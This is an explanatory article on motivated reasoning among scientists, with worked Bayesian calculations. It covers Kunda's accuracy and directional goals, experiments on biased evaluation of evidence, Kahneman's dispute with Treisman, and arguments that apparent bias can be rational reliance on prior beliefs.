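# Motivated reasoning in scientific judgement: how pride, group loyalty and fear affect which evidence researchers accept

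## What motivated reasoning is and why it is hard to detect in science

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach the conclusion one wants while believing one is only following the evidence. Psychologists have mostly studied it outside science, in people weighing news about their health, abilities or political party. Scientists can also have reasons to want a particular conclusion. They may have spent twenty years on a theory, belong to a school that defends it, or worry about what a failed replication (a repeat of an earlier study that does not find the same effect) would do to their careers. How much such motives affect the way researchers judge studies, data and rival theories is disputed, as is whether an outsider could tell.

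### Two kinds of goal

Most later work on motivated reasoning starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), by the social psychologist Ziva Kunda, which distinguishes two goals a person can have when reasoning. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular conclusion. Kunda counted any wish or preference about the outcome as a motive, so the idea covers both a smoker's hope that cigarettes are safe and a chemist's hope that a new catalyst works. Both goals motivate reasoning, but most writers now use "motivated reasoning" only for the directional kind, as Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller do in their review of the field, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (2025).

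Hutmacher and colleagues treat the two goals as separate quantities, so the same person can care a great deal both about being right and about which answer is right. This probably describes most working scientists.

Accuracy goals change how people think. In a simulated murder trial that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran in 1983, participants who expected to justify their verdict to others were less biased toward whatever evidence came first, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. Wanting to be right does not guarantee freedom from bias, though. Kunda suspected that a strong accuracy goal might sometimes increase the bias from a directional goal, because a person who thinks longer has more time to build a case for the answer they want. Nobody had properly tested this when she wrote.

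On Kunda's account, people who want to reach a conclusion try to build an argument for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if the argument holds up. In an experiment that Kunda and Klein published in 1989, participants expected to play a history trivia game and saw a sample of another player's answers, all of them correct. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than those who expected to play with him. They also thought that the average student was better at such questions and that luck played a larger part, both of which make a perfect score less impressive. Yet even the future opponents rated him above average, because they could not argue away the score.

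Motivated reasoning is commonly called rationalisation. People build reasons for a conclusion they already favour and mistake them for the reasons they hold it. They do not notice that they would have found different reasons if they had wanted a different conclusion.

It is unclear how much the need to justify a conclusion constrains scientists. Data leave less room for wishful interpretation than a first impression of a stranger does. But trained researchers know many respectable objections to a study, such as a small sample, a missing control group or a crude measure, and at least one of them applies to almost any study.

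### What motivated reasoning is not

Motivated reasoners believe their own conclusions, which distinguishes motivated reasoning from fraud and deliberate advocacy. A researcher who invents data knows that the data are false. A barrister defending a client knows that the case is one-sided, as does a scientist who agrees to argue one side of a public debate.

The political scientists Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, describe a related behaviour they call motivated responding, in which people give survey answers they do not believe, perhaps to show support for their party. The scientific equivalent would be a referee who harshly criticises a rival's paper while privately thinking it sound. This referee is dishonest, whereas one engaged in motivated reasoning is self-deceived, but both could write the same report.

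Confirmation bias is harder to separate from motivated reasoning. It is the tendency to favour what one already believes when searching for, judging or remembering evidence, whatever the cause. A geologist with no stake in the age of a rock can fall into it simply by noticing what she expects to see. Motivated reasoning starts from a wish. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan (2016) distinguished the two by how people weigh new evidence. People showing confirmation bias weigh it by their existing beliefs, while people engaged in politically motivated reasoning, the form Kahan studies, weigh it by a wish to keep their views in line with their group's. Observers mistake one for the other because the same group loyalty usually produced the existing beliefs too.

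Researchers can try to distinguish motivated reasoning from simply defending an old belief by changing what is at stake. People with strong free-market views tend to doubt climate change. Kahan and several colleagues told some of them about geoengineering, a technological fix that would remove the need for limits on emissions, and they then rated the evidence for global warming as much stronger. Kahan reasoned that people who were just defending an old belief about the climate would not have changed their ratings.

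### What evidence ought to do to a belief

Anyone who accuses a scientist of giving a result too little weight needs some idea of the right weight. The usual yardstick is Bayesian updating, a rule from probability theory. It needs two numbers. The prior belief, or prior, is how probable someone thinks a claim is before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule works in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

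posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after the evidence has come in. Suppose two researchers read the same trial of a treatment, and the result is positive. The optimist starts out 80% sure that the treatment works, and the sceptic 20% sure. A positive result would turn up in 60% of such trials if the treatment works and in 20% if it does not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The optimist's prior odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4. Multiplying them by 3 gives posterior odds of 12, which is a probability of 12/13, or about 0.92. The sceptic's odds rise from 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, to 0.75, which is a probability of about 0.43.

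Both have now changed their estimates by exactly the right amount, but they still disagree about whether the treatment probably works. The optimist's odds were sixteen times the sceptic's before the trial and still are. The two will agree only as results accumulate. Four independent trials of the same strength would raise the sceptic's probability to about 0.95 and the optimist's to more than 0.99.

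A sceptic who dismisses the first result stays at 0.2, and if she dismisses the next three she will still be at 0.2 after the fourth trial. She has in effect used a likelihood ratio of 1. Kahan points out that Bayes' theorem doesn't forbid this, because it covers only how to use a likelihood ratio, not where to get it. A motivated reasoner can therefore do the calculation correctly and still be biased by her wish when she decides how much the result counts.

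### Why one judgement fits two explanations

Not every scientist whose probability stays at 0.2 is engaging in motivated reasoning. A sceptic may have read the trial a year ago and already taken it into account, in which case the correct likelihood ratio for a second reading is 1. She may also have sound reasons to think the trial was badly run.

Kahan gives an example of how misleading the resulting pattern can be. He imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study supporting human-caused climate change, and all six agree that its likelihood ratio is 3. Two of the Republicans already knew the study, so they rightly do not count it again. The third starts at odds of 0.01 to 1 and triples them, which raises her confidence from about 1% to 3%. The study is new to all three Democrats, and one of them moves from 33% to 60%. The average gap between the parties grows from about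 38 percentage points to about 55. An observer would see the two groups moving apart over the same evidence, though nobody in the example has distorted it.

The idea that people confuse wishing with expecting is much older than this formulation. Francis Bacon wrote in *The new Organon* (1620) that "what a man had rather were true he more readily believes", and he named pride and deference to common opinion among the reasons people reject things. In a passage that Hutmacher and colleagues quote, he also wrote that people cling to a view because it is "an accepted belief" or because it "pleases" them. Modern research began with Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that contradictory beliefs cause discomfort and that people relieve it by changing one of them. In one experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith induced participants to describe a dull task as fun, and the participants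 afterwards rated it more favourably themselves. In the 1970s critics replied that prior beliefs could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without any motive, and some theorists concluded that experiments could not settle the matter. Kunda answered them in her article, arguing that wishes act through ordinary memory and inference by steering which beliefs and rules come to mind, and that explanations without motives could no longer account for all the findings.

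Kunda conceded, though, that some findings that seemed to show motivated reasoning could be explained without it. In 1965 Kassarjian and Cohen found that smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. This looks like motivated reasoning, but Kunda noted that smokers may have thought smoking less dangerous before they saw the report. She made the same point about experiments in which people who had done badly on a test then found fault with research that supported it. People with good grounds for thinking themselves able have some reason to doubt a test that gives them a low score.

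Scientists tend to work on theories they think are true, and the work then gives them a reason to want those theories to be true. Their wishes and expectations therefore agree most of the time. Suppose a psychologist has found an effect in a dozen of her own experiments and now referees a paper that failed to find it. She calls the study weak. She may dread what it would do to her reputation, or she may have seen the effect so often that a botched experiment really is the likelier explanation. Her low rating fits either cause, which Druckman and McGrath call the observational equivalence problem, and there is a formal proof that the two causes can produce the same judgement. The informative cases are those where wish and expectation differ, such as a drug developer who privately expects her own compound to fail, but they are uncommon and hard to spot from a published review.

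Experiments do not necessarily solve this problem. In a common design, everyone reads the same study methods, but some people are given a result they would like to be true and others an unwelcome one. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that changing the result also changes things other than motivation that affect reasoning. One likely example is how plausible the reader finds the result. Asking people separately what they expect and what they want is better, but Hutmacher and colleagues note that it may not be enough, because desires shape beliefs in some people and beliefs shape desires in others.

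Motivated reasoning is also hard to detect without a known right answer. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, explain that even an observer who knows a person's belief before and after some piece of information cannot judge the change without knowing the true likelihood of that information. Experimenters can supply one artificially, for instance with a message that is correct two times in three, and then compare people's updates with the proper one, but this makes the task less realistic. A journal article comes with no such figure, and nobody can say whether its methods deserved a six or a seven out of ten.

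Asking scientists about their own bias is not much help in detecting motivated reasoning. The 2024 review *Science of science* describes one study in which ecologists showed little awareness of their unconscious biases and another in which forensic specialists regarded their judgements as close to infallible. If Kunda is right about how justification works, a motivated reasoner is unlikely to notice it. Druckman and McGrath think researchers are surely vulnerable at times, and wonder whether they were themselves while gathering their evidence, but they leave open how much this matters for scientific progress.

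Researchers take three positions on this difficulty. Kunda's successors hold that motives distort how people weigh evidence, and that scientific training does not remove the distortion. Their critics hold that most apparent bias is reasonable reliance on prior knowledge, so a specialist who doubts a surprising result is usually reasoning well. Others focus less on individuals and hold that a scientific community can correct its members' errors.

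## The position that motives distort the weighing of evidence

Kunda and the researchers who built on her work think a wish biases a scientist through many small choices, each of which the scientist could defend, rather than through a refusal to look at the data. Take again the psychologist refereeing a paper that failed to find the effect from her own dozen experiments, and suppose that the paper is sound but she wishes it were not. Her wish could affect what else she reads before judging the paper, which earlier studies come to mind, how closely she checks the methods, what standard she holds them to, and whether she lowers her confidence in the effect.

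In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, the political scientists Taber and Lodge (2006) suggest that researchers routinely accept results that confirm their hypotheses more or less at face value. When a result goes against them, they write, researchers look for flaws and recode variables, and rethink the hypothesis only if all this fails, so bad theories last longer than they should. Taber and Lodge offer this as an observation about their own profession and did not test it. They also warn against pushing the comparison between scientists and ordinary citizens too far, because science has safeguards such as peer review. Most of the experiments supporting the position that motives distort the weighing of evidence used students or members of the public, so applying their findings to researchers requires assuming that researchers reason similarly.

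### Seeking and remembering evidence

Taber and Lodge ran two experiments with 262 students from introductory politics courses. In one task, each student could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments about gun control or affirmative action, each labelled with the organisation it came from. Taber and Lodge asked them to be even-handed and told them they would have to explain the issue to other students. The students who knew most about politics still took 70–75% of their arguments from groups on their own side. Knowledgeable opponents of stricter gun control opened, on average, six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

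Researchers can select their evidence before they collect any, by choosing which experiments to run. In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that theorists do not realise how far the experiments they plan favour their own views. When they consider possible experiments, he said, they intuitively pick the ones likely to support those views.

In 2009 Hart and colleagues pooled studies in which people chose what information to look at. The odds of choosing congenial information were 1.92 times the odds of choosing uncongenial information. Hutmacher and colleagues note that clinical psychologists show the same preference when making diagnoses, so professional training does not seem to remove it.

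Wishes can also affect memory. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong told some students that introverts do better in life and others that extraverts do. Those told that introverts do better recalled more occasions when they had behaved like introverts, and recalled them faster. In a 1997 experiment by McDonald and Hirt, people who liked a fellow student misremembered some of his earlier marks as lower, which made his final marks look like an improvement. However, Eagly and colleagues pooled the memory studies in 1999 and found that, on average, people remember information that agrees with their attitudes only slightly better, with large differences between studies. Hutmacher and colleagues conclude from more recent work that selective memory often plays no prominent role.

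Neither average is strong evidence about motivation, because motivated people might also seek out and remember information they dislike. A researcher who dreads a rival's paper, for example, might read it closely to see how the rival thinks, or remember its arguments so that she can answer them. Hutmacher and colleagues therefore point out that both seeking and avoiding unwelcome information can count as signs of motivated reasoning. Whatever people did in these studies could have been called motivated, so the studies cannot test the idea very well.

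### Judging the study

The clearest evidence concerns how people judge information they have been given. The psychologist Peter Ditto and colleagues told participants that they had tested positive for an enzyme, which the experimenters had invented. Some heard that the enzyme was good for their health and others that it was bad. Molden and Higgins report in *Motivated Thinking* that participants given bad news largely dismissed the test when told its false positive rate was 10%, and thought it only somewhat more valid when the rate was 0.05%. Those given good news rated the test highly valid at either rate.

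The group with good news made the clearer mistake, because anyone weighing the evidence properly should have cared about the difference between the two error rates. If the test never misses the enzyme, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10 at the first rate and 2,000 at the second.

People's motives can also affect how they judge scientific studies. In a 1989 experiment by Sherman and Kunda, people read a detailed report that caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Heavy caffeine consumers who read that it sped up the disease found the report less convincing, as did light consumers who read that it slowed the disease down. Both groups also listed fewer strengths in the methods and rated features of the study as less sound.

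Lord, Ross and Lepper had found something similar ten years earlier among supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Each participant read one study concluding that executions deter crime and another concluding that they do not. Participants found more fault with the methods of the study that contradicted them, complaining of such things as small samples and non-random selection. Kunda points out, though, that the experimenters had supplied the criticisms. After reading only one study, and before seeing any criticisms, all the participants moved towards its conclusion, whatever they had believed before. Trained researchers already know such criticisms and would not need an experimenter to supply them.

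Motives can also change the standard people use to judge evidence. In a well-known puzzle, readers are told that a witness identified the cab in a hit-and-run accident as green, how reliable the witness is, and what share of the city's cabs are green. People usually ignore the share of green cabs. Ginossar and Trope asked some participants to answer as the lawyer for the green cab company, and these participants did use it, giving much lower estimates of the company's guilt when green cabs were rare. Kunda thought they might just have been thinking harder. Answering as a lawyer is also closer to advocacy than to self-deception, so this study is weaker evidence than the caffeine study.

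Hutmacher and colleagues describe a subtler way to change the standard. People may judge a politician they dislike by how politicians ought to behave, and one they like by how other politicians do behave. The psychologist refereeing the failed replication could do the same without noticing, judging it against an ideal experiment and her own dozen studies against the usual practice in her field.

### Revising the belief

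In some experiments people revise their beliefs more after welcome information than after unwelcome information. Hutmacher and colleagues report two objections to this finding. Some critics think the asymmetry is a statistical artefact of the experimental designs. Others argue that people have no control over the final step of updating their beliefs, so their wishes can affect it only through the earlier steps of selecting and judging information.

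The earlier steps, choosing which studies to read and judging how strong each one is, might be enough to distort a conclusion. Suppose a reader starts out 50% sure of a claim she wants to be true, in a field where the evidence is evenly split and every study has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in one direction or the other. If she reads four studies on each side and weighs them properly, she ends at 50%. If she reads five welcome studies and three unwelcome ones, she ends at about 69%. If she reads four of each but treats every unwelcome study as if its ratio were only 1.2, she ends at about 71%. Each bias looks small on its own, but together they take her to about 81%.

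Taber and Lodge found such a shift in another part of their experiments, where students rated the strength of eight political arguments, four on each side, and answered the same attitude questions before and after. Among the most knowledgeable third who rated arguments about affirmative action, attitudes became about 27% more extreme, though everyone had seen the same balanced set. Attitudes polarised among the students with the most lopsided ratings but did not change significantly among the most even-handed. Taber and Lodge acknowledge that earlier attempts to measure such polarisation directly had mostly failed. The study usually cited for it, by Lord and his colleagues, had only asked participants whether they felt their views had shifted. Taber and Lodge blame the failures on tame materials and crude attitude scales.

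In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman relied on studies of behavioural priming, such as one in which people who had been thinking about old age walked more slowly. Other researchers later discredited many of these studies, and he publicly retracted the chapter. But he said he could not think of a single important opinion that he had changed as a result.

This was not necessarily wishful thinking. Kahneman himself cites experiments by the psychologist Lee Ross in which participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received invented scores. After the experimenters explained that the scores were meaningless, participants with high scores still thought they were unusually good at reading people. Those with low scores still thought they were bad at it, which they can hardly have wanted to believe.

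### Reasoning differently or reasoning more

Researchers who agree that motives bias judgement disagree about how. Kunda argued that people reason differently about unwelcome evidence because their wishes affect which memories, beliefs and statistical rules come to mind. She suggested that a wish might do this just by determining which question a person asks. Someone who hopes a study is wrong asks whether it is wrong, and she finds faults because people ordinarily tend to look for things that fit the idea they are testing. Kunda also considered a stronger version, in which the wish leads the person to keep asking new questions, such as whether the method is faulty, the researcher is incompetent or the results are weak.

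Ditto argues that people accept welcome evidence quickly but keep examining unwelcome evidence, and anyone who examines a study for long enough will probably find something wrong with it. In experiments by Ditto and his colleagues, people spent longer on unfavourable evidence and thought of more reasons why it might be unreliable. They were much less critical when the experimenters kept their minds busy, which prevented this extra effort.

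If Ditto is right, the psychologist may be examining the failed replication as she should, and her mistake was failing to examine her own dozen experiments as closely. If Kunda is right, examining her own experiments closely would not be enough, because she would judge them by rules that suited her.

Taber and Lodge secretly timed students as they rated eight arguments. On average, the students spent only a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, but the most knowledgeable students and those with the strongest feelings spent four to seven seconds longer, an increase of 25–50%. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge also asked students to list their thoughts about two arguments on each side. The students listed about two and a half thoughts per argument. They listed far more about the arguments they disagreed with, and almost all of those thoughts were attacks. When students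 brought in facts or arguments of their own, these overwhelmingly supported what they already believed.

The students thought more about unwelcome arguments, as Ditto would expect, and did so one-sidedly, as Kunda would. Had they simply thought for longer, without bias, they should have found some merits too. Hutmacher and colleagues see no reason why both accounts can't be true. But extra scrutiny doesn't prove that readers want a claim to be false, since surprise may also prompt it. Sherman and Kunda found that readers examined the surprising claim that caffeine is good for you about as critically as a threatening one.

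In these experiments the most knowledgeable students were the most biased, and the least knowledgeable showed little or no bias in their ratings. Taber and Lodge think that knowledge gives people more arguments to use against evidence they dislike. If that held for scientists, expertise would make them more biased, but the wider evidence is mixed. Hutmacher and colleagues cite studies in which people with better scientific reasoning were less biased, others in which they used their skill to defend what they already thought, and recent work that found no stable differences between individuals. Knowing a lot about politics is also different from knowing how to run an experiment.

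### Reward and coherence

It is still unclear why people stop thinking at one point rather than another. Some researchers try to explain this with reinforcement learning, in which people learn to repeat what has brought rewards and avoid what has brought trouble. Being right is rewarding, but so is agreeing with colleagues. On this account, the brain predicts how rewarding a line of thought will be and drops the unpleasant ones early, often before the person is aware of them. The psychologist might begin to wonder whether her dozen experiments shared a flaw, feel uneasy about redoing them, and find herself thinking about the replication's sample size instead. Reaching a comfortable conclusion would itself be rewarding, which could explain why people stop thinking sooner when the evidence is welcome.

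The direct evidence for this comes from much simpler tasks. Hutmacher and colleagues cite work by Palminteri and others, who found a similar bias when people learned in abstract tasks with no personal relevance. Palminteri and Lebreton leave open whether the same brain mechanism produces this bias and the kind that appears in arguments about politics or science.

A legal scholar and a psychologist, Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, explain the bias by the mind's tendency to make beliefs fit together. They treat a judgement as a network. Every piece of evidence, belief, feeling and possible conclusion is a point in the network, with a positive value if the person accepts it and a negative value if she rejects it. Links between points are positive when two things go together and negative when they conflict. The coherence of the network is

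coherence = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the values of two points and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between them. The sum is halved because it counts each pair twice. According to Simon and Read, the mind adjusts the values, mostly without the person noticing, until the total is as high as possible.

Suppose the psychologist thinks the replication's methods are good (0.5) and its conclusion is false (−0.5), and that good methods go with true conclusions (a link of 1). This pair adds 1 × 0.5 × (−0.5), or −0.25, to the total. She can raise that to +0.25 either by accepting the conclusion (0.5) or by deciding that the methods are bad (−0.5). Which one she chooses depends on the rest of the network, including how strongly she believes in her effect and how much she wants it to be real.

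The conclusion people reach can change how they see the evidence for it. In 1999 Holyoak and Simon asked people to rate six disputed points that bore on a libel case, first in isolation and later as part of deciding the case. In the first round, five of the six ratings had almost no correlation with the verdict the person eventually reached. In the second round, all six correlated with the verdict, at between 0.52 and 0.69. People had changed their views on the separate points to match their verdicts, in which they were highly confident.

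Simon and Read include wishes as further points in the network. In a 2015 study, Simon and several colleagues gave participants an ambiguous case about a student accused of cheating. They told some participants that widespread cheating was hurting the university and other students, to make them want to side with the university. In a computer model of the case, this wish strengthened the guilty verdict, the incriminating facts, and the anger and dislike towards the student. The model's values had a correlation of 0.68 with the participants' average ratings.

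The coherence account only partly supports the view that motives distort the weighing of evidence. It explains how a wish could affect someone's view of a study's methods, but the people in the libel experiment changed how they judged the evidence even though they had no obvious stake in the verdict.

### Kahneman's dispute with Anne Treisman

Kahneman's best example of scientists explaining away evidence involves his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. About forty years before the lecture, they were studying an effect in visual perception. They agreed about the experiments but disagreed about the role of attention in the effect. With a conference coming up, Kahneman proposed an experiment to settle the matter.

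Kahneman designed a study whose expected result he thought Treisman could not explain, and got her to agree beforehand that this result would contradict her theory. The result came out as he had predicted, but within minutes she had a plausible explanation of why it was compatible with her view. The same thing happened with a second study. Eventually Treisman lost patience and designed a critical test of his theory. Kahneman accepted the test, the result came out as she had expected, and he promptly explained it away. He joked that having to explain an unwelcome result added 15 points to a person's IQ.

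On his account, this happens without dishonesty. People normally reason forwards, from a theory to what it implies. To get from your own theory to a result that your opponent expects, you need some extra assumption. That assumption is hard to find, because otherwise the experiment would not be a serious test. The result probably follows from your opponent's theory, so the lazy course is to concede in advance that it would count against your own.

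It is easier to explain a result with your theory once you know the result, because you only need to find a small change to the theory that leads to what happened, rather than imagine what might happen. Having found one, you feel that your mistake was accepting the test, since the experiment seems to have proved nothing, and you don't feel that you are refusing to admit you were wrong. Kahneman thought that reasons generally work this way: "People believe the reasons because they believe in the conclusion."

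People hardly need to want a particular conclusion to do any of this. That wish may have more effect on when they look for the extra assumption. Molden and Higgins describe work by Tetlock on people whose favoured theories had made predictions. When a prediction failed, these people thought of ways in which it had almost come true, but when one succeeded, they did not think about how nearly it had failed. If Treisman and Kahneman were like this, each would have looked for an extra assumption only after a prediction failed.

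The story is one participant's recollection, and it does not prove that either researcher was wrong to amend a theory, since the extra assumption is sometimes true. But it is worrying that both kept making such amendments after agreeing in advance what would count against them. Kahneman later proposed rules for joint studies that allow for this tendency.

### Limits on wishful reasoning

These researchers all think that people are limited in what they can persuade themselves to believe, because they need to appear objective, a point Kunda stressed. In one of the introversion studies, introverts who learned that extraverts do better rated themselves as somewhat more extraverted, but still much less extraverted than extraverts rated themselves. In the caffeine experiment, threatened readers found the study weaker than other readers did, but still agreed that some parts of it were stronger than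 others. Molden and Higgins add that people flatter themselves more on vague traits than on precise ones such as punctuality. Likewise, researchers probably have more room for wishful judgements in fields where theories are loose and measurements are open to interpretation.

Hutmacher and colleagues cite research by Redlawsk and others suggesting that people change their minds once they meet an overwhelming amount of contrary evidence. Taber and Lodge expect attitudes to harden until that point, even when most of the evidence is unwelcome. They concede that it is reasonable to give weight to a carefully formed view, and that experiments may be unable to show where sensible scepticism ends and bias begins.

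Finally, false beliefs can harm the people who hold them. Someone who wrongly thinks he is a gifted athlete will find out as soon as he competes. The risk of harm does not always prevent self-deception, and Kunda warned that people who play down early signs of skin cancer may die as a result. Bad consequences probably correct false beliefs best when they come quickly. In basic science they may take years, and a theorist can do good work in the meantime. Kahneman and Treisman both kept their theories, gave two successful talks at the conference, and published a joint paper on the experiments eight years later.

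## The position that apparent bias is reasonable use of prior knowledge

Kahneman and Treisman each kept a theory after a test contradicted it. Whether that was a fault depends on how well supported the theories were and how much could have gone wrong with the tests. Several psychologists and political scientists raise the same point about most of the evidence for motivated reasoning. They argue that a scientist with good reason to believe a theory also has good reason to suspect a study that contradicts it, so we can't tell from her suspicion alone what she wants.

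The argument is easiest to accept in extreme cases. When physicists seemed to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light, the sensible response was to doubt the detectors, which turned out to be faulty. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), who study motivated reasoning about politics, concede that it may be rational to discard information far from one's prior belief, because it may seem less plausible.

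### Trust in the source

Druckman and McGrath make the case in detail for the American public's beliefs about climate change. They describe a person who wants only to be accurate. She has a best guess about something, and when she meets new information she moves towards it by an amount that depends on how credible she finds it:

new guess = old guess + w × (reported value − old guess)

The weight w that a researcher gives a new result is the variance of her prior estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the variance she assigns to the result. Suppose two researchers think an effect has size 0.5, with a variance of 0.01, and a new study's estimate is zero. One of them trusts the laboratory and assigns its estimate a variance of 0.01 too, so w is 0.5 and her estimate drops to 0.25. The other thinks the laboratory is careless and assigns its estimate a variance of 0.09, so w is 0.1 and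 her estimate drops only to 0.45. Both updates follow Bayes' theorem, which does not require researchers to trust the same laboratories.

Druckman and McGrath apply this argument to findings that others had attributed to motivated reasoning. In an experiment by Bolsen and Druckman, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change persuaded most groups, but not Republicans who knew a lot about politics. These Republicans may have been protecting a belief, or they may have discounted the message because they had little faith in climate scientists. Even people whose views shift in the opposite direction from a message may be reasoning accurately. If someone overhears a well-informed speaker advising people whose interests are opposed to hers, she can sensibly do the reverse of what the speaker recommends.

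These cases are hard to interpret because people tend to find a source credible when it shares their beliefs. The same is presumably true of researchers, who learn whether to trust a laboratory partly from whether the laboratory's results hold up, and judge whether they do partly by what they already think is true.

Druckman and McGrath conclude that the climate research had produced little clear evidence of motivated reasoning, not that motivated reasoning is rare. They also think that people who want to be accurate can still form false beliefs. In one study they cite, a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe that there is a scientific consensus. Both groups ended up further from the truth, though neither seems to have been protecting its old beliefs.

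In one model of accurate reasoning, a reasoner's rating of a report may depend on what she thinks of its source, but not on her prior belief about the question the report addresses. By this standard, a sceptic who calls a study weak because she doubts its conclusion is showing a directional goal. This condition is too strict for ratings of a study's quality.

### Why a surprising result lowers the rating of a study

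Suppose a study has a 0.7 chance of being sound, judging by its methods. If it is sound, it gives a positive result with probability 0.8 when the effect is real and 0.1 when it is not. An unsound study gives a positive result half the time either way. Two readers agree on all of this, but one starts 90% sure that the effect is real and the other 10% sure.

The study comes out positive. The believer expected a sound study to do that with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73. She expected it of an unsound study with probability 0.5. The chance that the study is sound, given its result, is therefore

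(0.7 × 0.73) / (0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.77

The sceptic expected a sound study to give a positive result with probability only 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.17. After the positive result, the same calculation gives her a probability of 0.44 that the study is sound. She now thinks it is probably unsound, although she had no preference about the outcome and agreed with the believer about the methods before seeing the result. A negative result would have raised her rating of the study and lowered the believer's.

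| | Reader who starts 90% sure | Reader who starts 10% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the study is sound, after a positive result | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Chance the study is sound, after a negative result | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Belief in the effect, after a positive result | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Belief in the effect, after a negative result | 0.77 | 0.04 |

Lord, Ross and Lepper found that people rated studies of the death penalty as more convincing and better conducted when the results agreed with their existing views. According to this position, people with no motive to defend their views would give similar ratings, because they too would judge new evidence by what they already believed, so the ratings can't show that anyone was motivated.

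The two readers disagree about the study's quality but give its result the same weight. Allowing for the chance that the study is unsound, a positive result has probability 0.71 if the effect is real and 0.22 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.2 for both readers. Druckman and McGrath's condition therefore holds for the weight of the evidence, though it fails for the rating. The sceptic should raise her probability that the effect is real from 10% to 26%, and she needs some further reason to stay at 10%. One might be that she already distrusted the laboratory. If she had given the study only a 0.2 chance of being sound before she saw the result, she should end at about 13%.

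*Reasoning about climate change* makes the same argument about uncertain sources. When new evidence conflicts with much of what a person knows, it may be more reasonable to conclude that the source is unreliable than that everything else is wrong. The paper also cites correlational work that offers another explanation of why the most knowledgeable students looked the most biased in Taber and Lodge's experiments. That work found that more reflective people relied more on their prior beliefs when judging new information. Once the researchers controlled for those beliefs, the link between cognitive sophistication and partisan bias disappeared. But wishes may have shaped the prior beliefs, and controlling for them would then remove part of the bias the researchers were looking for.

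### Which assumption to blame

A theory predicts a result only together with other assumptions. A psychologist might assume, for example, that participants understood the instructions and that the software recorded their answers correctly. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The philosopher W. V. Quine extended this point to all beliefs about the world, and philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine problem.

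The psychologist Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses prior knowledge to explain why people hold on to beliefs that evidence seems to refute. The orbit of Uranus did not fit Newton's theory of gravity. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were no further planets. Astronomers found Neptune the following year. Le Verrier then proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Many astronomers reported seeing it, and he died convinced that it existed. It did not, and Einstein's general relativity later accounted for the irregularity. Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times, so it is hard to call his reasoning biased only in the case where he was wrong.

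Gershman adapts a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens for how much a failed prediction should reduce belief in a theory. Call the theory h and the background assumption a, and suppose that the failure does nothing except show that h and a are not both true. Then

P(h | failure) = P(h)(1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(h)P(a|h))

Here P(a|h) is the probability of the assumption given the theory, which is simply P(a) if the two are independent. Suppose they are, and that the theory has a probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6. Before the test, the probability that both are true is 0.54, that only the theory is true 0.36, that only the assumption is true 0.06, and that neither is true 0.04. The failed test rules out the case where both are true. The other three probabilities add up to 0.46, so each is divided by 0.46 to make them add up to 1. The theory's probability falls to 0.36/0.46, or about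 0.78, and the assumption's falls to 0.06/0.46, or about 0.13.

When a prediction fails, the less certain belief loses more credibility. Gershman stresses that this is rational inference, not motivated reasoning, though he does not deny that motivated reasoning exists. A well-tested assumption would protect the theory much less. If the assumption's probability were 0.95 instead of 0.6, the theory's probability would fall to 0.31.

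The formula also limits how long a researcher can reasonably blame other assumptions for a theory's failed tests. If the theory fails four tests, and each test depends on a new independent assumption with a probability of 0.6, belief in the theory should fall from 0.9 to 0.78, 0.59, 0.37 and then 0.19. The calculation therefore justifies a belief of 0.78 after the first failure, but not after the fourth.

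It also assumes, generously to the theory, that if the theory is true and the assumption false, the failure was certain to happen. If a false assumption would have produced the failure only 30% of the time, while a false theory would still have produced it every time, the theory's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.52. Gershman argues that people do tend to make the generous assumption, considering only a few alternative explanations, each of which would make the odd result nearly inevitable. He cites an experiment in which four-year-olds saw a cause that worked only some of the time and inferred that something hidden was blocking it. That may describe how people think, but it does not justify a referee's assuming that a vague complaint about the participants would fully explain a failed replication.

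The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, objects that the Bayesian treatment does not solve the problem of what to blame for a failed prediction, whereas scientists often do solve it by testing the background assumptions separately. In the 1920s Rutherford and Pettersson disagreed about whether certain materials gave off charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen and Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick showed that Pettersson's assistants reported just as many flashes when no particles could have been present, which made a prior about the assistants unnecessary. Many complaints about a study can be checked like this, and a referee who makes one without caring whether anyone checks it gives some grounds for suspecting bias.

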